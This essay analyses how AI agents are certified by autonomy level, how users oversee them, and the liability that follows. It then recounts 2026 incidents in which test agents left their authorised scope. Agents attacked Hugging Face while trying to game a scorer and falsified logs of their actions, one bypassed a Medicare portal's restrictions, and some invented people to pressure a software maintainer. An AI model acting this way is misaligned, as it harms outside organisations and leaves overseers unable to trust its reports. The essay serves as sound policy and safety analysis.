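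Another group first set general rules. They chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask or could never act when spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. This cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but people did not become stricter when asked less often, and about 60% of the excessive actions went through. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

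Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers partly because they saw fewer requests, and those requests were in plain language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a program called "setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code hidden in the file to run. Weaknesses in user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analysed. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the requests contained too little information.

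Checking the finished work is difficult too. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use a web-browsing agent. The employees, together with the agent, got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order, although the basket contained only two.

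The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. These are small studies, but they suggest that a clearer record of an agent's work can reassure people without helping them judge it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which draws on interviews and other early research with 12 people, reports that users can describe lapses in their oversight but may not recognise them at the time. A certifying body therefore shouldn't rely on asking users how carefully they check.

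People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger. Even so, a level 3 agent that asks a few substantial questions may get more real oversight than a level 4 agent that asks for hundreds of approvals.

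A developer could also require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, so an agent would ask for approval about eight times per 1,000 actions. The agent might fail to recognise these actions, a problem that Feng and colleagues also leave open. Separate software could catch the obvious cases, for example by stopping every payment until the user confirms it.

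### Scales that measure something else

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace graded scales of automation to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank wrote for remote-controlled undersea equipment in the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank's scale makes a distinction in the middle that Feng and colleagues' scale lacks. At one level, the computer acts only if a person approves. At the next, it announces what it will do in time for the person to stop it, and at the one after that, it acts first and reports afterwards. If the person doesn't respond, an agent that needs approval does nothing, while an agent that waits for a veto goes ahead. Because people often fail to pay attention, a certificate should specify what happens when the user doesn't respond.

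Other scales separate what an agent can affect from how independently it acts. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and add five levels of agency:

1. The agent works only with material the user supplies.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
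4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or an official filing.

At agency level 3, the research agent could run at the highest level of autonomy and do little harm beyond wasting its user's time. If it could also publish its findings as official statistics, the same level of autonomy would be much riskier. Safin and Balta argue that autonomy and agency are linked in practice, because a person has fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent. Developers can still set the two levels separately, as Feng and colleagues say, but not every combination is acceptable. Safin and Balta suggest, for example, that an agent save its changes as pending until a person confirms them, which gives that person a chance to catch errors without supervising every step.

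ARC combines many such factors into a single rating. A company scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how sensitive its data are and whether its actions are reversible. The agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or if it is at Feng and colleagues' level 5. This rule keeps low scores from offsetting a serious danger, but it puts very different agents in the same group. A calculator that runs unattended would be high-risk, and so would an assistant with long-term memory, whatever its other scores. To decide which agents to examine first, a company would still have to look at the separate scores.

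*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, uses levels of autonomy to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm, an idea it borrows from British law on self-driving cars. Users would be mainly liable for agents at the lower levels, and developers would take on more liability as users lost control. The briefing's summary treats level 3 as the start of the transition, but its main text still counts it among the levels where the user is in charge.

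Interface recognises that the comparison with cars is imperfect. A self-driving car needs authorisation from a British regulator, but nobody gives agents similar approval. If users were never liable for the most autonomous agents, they might also use them carelessly. Interface would therefore leave users some responsibility for choosing a suitable agent.

It also suggests that stricter liability at level 5 could encourage developers to build agents with more points of control, such as approval for payments. But the easiest way to add one is another approval request, which users probably wouldn't read. If that request moved the agent down a level, it would also shift some of the liability to the user. Courts could prevent this by asking whether an ordinary user had a realistic chance of noticing the problem. If users caught only one dangerous action in 20 during tests, the developer would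 struggle to argue that the user was in control.

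## AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

In 2026 several AI agents exceeded their authorised scope (the actions, systems and data they had permission to use) and got into the computers of real organisations. All the agents described here belonged to AI companies or government testers, not to ordinary customers. Some of the limits they broke were instructions, and others were technical barriers around the agents.

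### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. Its test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions restricted the agent to one specified flaw. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

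The agents broke all three limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Agents also got into an application run by a customer of another company, and took control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

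The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many already had a way to produce the flag, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got it. They searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got the flag, so the attack could not have improved their results. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

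Impossible tasks made this much more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there.

Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined it. A few refused. One agent paused because nobody had authorised it to harm a real company, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission. Feng and colleagues' certificates have the same weakness, since the "user" may be another agent.

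OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant these signs were. They fixed the immediate fault and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes other warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI had software for monitoring a model's written reasoning but did not use it during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

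Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with them. The questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also could not run the main model. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of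 their own actions. These cases were small trials, but they show that an inspector cannot always rely on an agent's log.

### The Medicare portal

The other incident began in June with a much more ordinary task, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. The agent had internet access but lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It visited a statistics portal that researchers use for aggregate figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal denied it access to some information, the agent found a way around the restriction and read non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

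OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government called the impact low. The delay in telling anyone caused more anger than the damage did.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Main intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The victim found out | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 11 September, from an OpenAI email |
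| The public found out | 16 July | 24 September |

On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems, saw it the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes these dates from nearly 100 pages of official messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

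At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough". It had waited because it wanted to establish more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more.

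The Medicare breach is the kind of incident that California's SB 53 would probably not require a developer to report.

### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

In July, AI models took unsanctioned actions during an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs, all directed at real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

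In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible without going out of scope. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour.

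The 10 runs are 8% of the total, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent trials. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

AISI's later experiment gives a cleaner comparison because everything happened inside a simulation. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, again with the cyber filters off, to see whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack:

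| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A certifying body that counted only how often an agent asks for permission would have rated Astra above the older models.

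### Why these are not rates in ordinary use

Customers normally use a model with its safeguards on. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standard ChatGPT software and instructions.

AISI's tasks were also unusual. Most people ask an agent to do something possible, and few tasks give it any reason to attack a stranger's software. If one task in 1,000 in ordinary use resembles the simulation, and normal safeguards reduce the rate of attacks a hundredfold, the attack rate falls from 29.2% to about three per million tasks. Both adjustments are guesses for this setting, but they show how far apart the rates in the simulation and in ordinary use could be. Even a tiny rate can matter, since a company's agents would make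 about 29 attacks a day if they performed ten million tasks daily.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its experiment. A model that detects signs of a simulation may behave better, as Cohen warned, or worse because nothing real is at stake. Nobody knows which effect was larger. OpenAI says in its safety overview of Astra that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions across OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both findings could be true, because AISI tested one kind of situation and OpenAI tested many.

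A low rate needs the same caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states in its change log that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

The measurements are more relevant to AI companies' own research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and Medicare, like AISI's, ran with reduced safeguards, which is normal for such tests. A rule that applies only when a company sells a model would not have covered either incident.

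### Pauses and a shelved model

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It cited the Hugging Face attack and the abilities of Astra, which it soon classed as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI now requires that any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have its reasoning monitored whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive a severe alert must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

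Anthropic also found that its models had broken into outside organisations in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the company paused some training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts as they happen.

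On 20 September, despite OpenAI's new controls, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to the summer's incidents on government websites.

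Days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had measured. The problem was what the model tended to do, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, so a model could stay below every such threshold and still exceed its limits.

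### What governments did

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for each company to have internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Those measures address some of the right weaknesses, since OpenAI had monitoring software and early warnings but made poor use of both. But nobody can enforce the accord in court.

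The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents did not cause it.

Australia set up a taskforce and is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government is also considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

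Meanwhile, models kept improving. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. On 1 December AISI reported that it and GPT-6 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders responded, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models were doing what AISI had asked, so the test is evidence of greater capability rather than disobedience, but it suggests that the next agent to leave its scope could do more damage.

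The day before AISI published, the British prime minister said it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that an AI safety summit was due at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

### Bad tests or a need for new rules?

One reading of these incidents is that careless people ran badly designed tests. Anthropic's supplier left a connection open, AISI gave some agents a faulty prompt, and OpenAI set agents impossible tasks without switching on its monitoring. Better security would have prevented much of this, and breaking into computers is already illegal. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in December that the tools and standards to protect against AI-powered attacks already exist and that only the urgency is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's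 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

This reading fits the Medicare breach least well, because the agent had an ordinary research task and the portal had refused it access. OpenAI's own analysis of the Hugging Face attack also looks beyond the test, to a training run that contributed to the main model. During that run, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common, and training reinforced them. Fixing one test would not remove behavior the model had learned in training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

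A more basic problem with existing liability law is that victims cannot sue over breaches they don't know about. Suppose each intrusion costs the victim $300,000 and one victim in five finds out who was responsible. The developer would then expect to pay $60,000 per intrusion, about what OpenAI spends on three hours of its search for past incidents. Criminal law may not fill this gap. Australia's taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the law suits AI agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Prosecutors may struggle to prove intent when nobody told the agent to break in.

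A duty to notify victims promptly would help, and many countries already have one for leaks of personal data. The case for an anticipatory rule rests more on how quickly a reasonable precaution went out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI wrote its new monitoring requirement, which is a capability threshold, after the attack. A regulator could have required developers to reconsider their safeguards at each new level of capability without predicting a message board or an attack on Hugging Face.

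One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a reason to act soon, but it doesn't justify every early rule. OpenAI had already told its agents which flaw to use and tried to keep them offline, so a law that only forbade agents to leave their scope would have repeated a limit that had failed. The incidents better support requiring developers to monitor internal tests, keep internet access off unless there is a good reason for it, and make sure someone can stop a run quickly.

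Very strict rules could also prevent useful tests. AISI learned what Mythos 5 would do by testing it under permissive conditions. Its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra shows that testers can learn some of this without exposing real people to the agent, though an agent's awareness of being in a simulation makes the results less certain.

It is still unclear how much of the behaviour came from training and how much from the tests. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI allowed some of this after the Hugging Face attack but was not required to.
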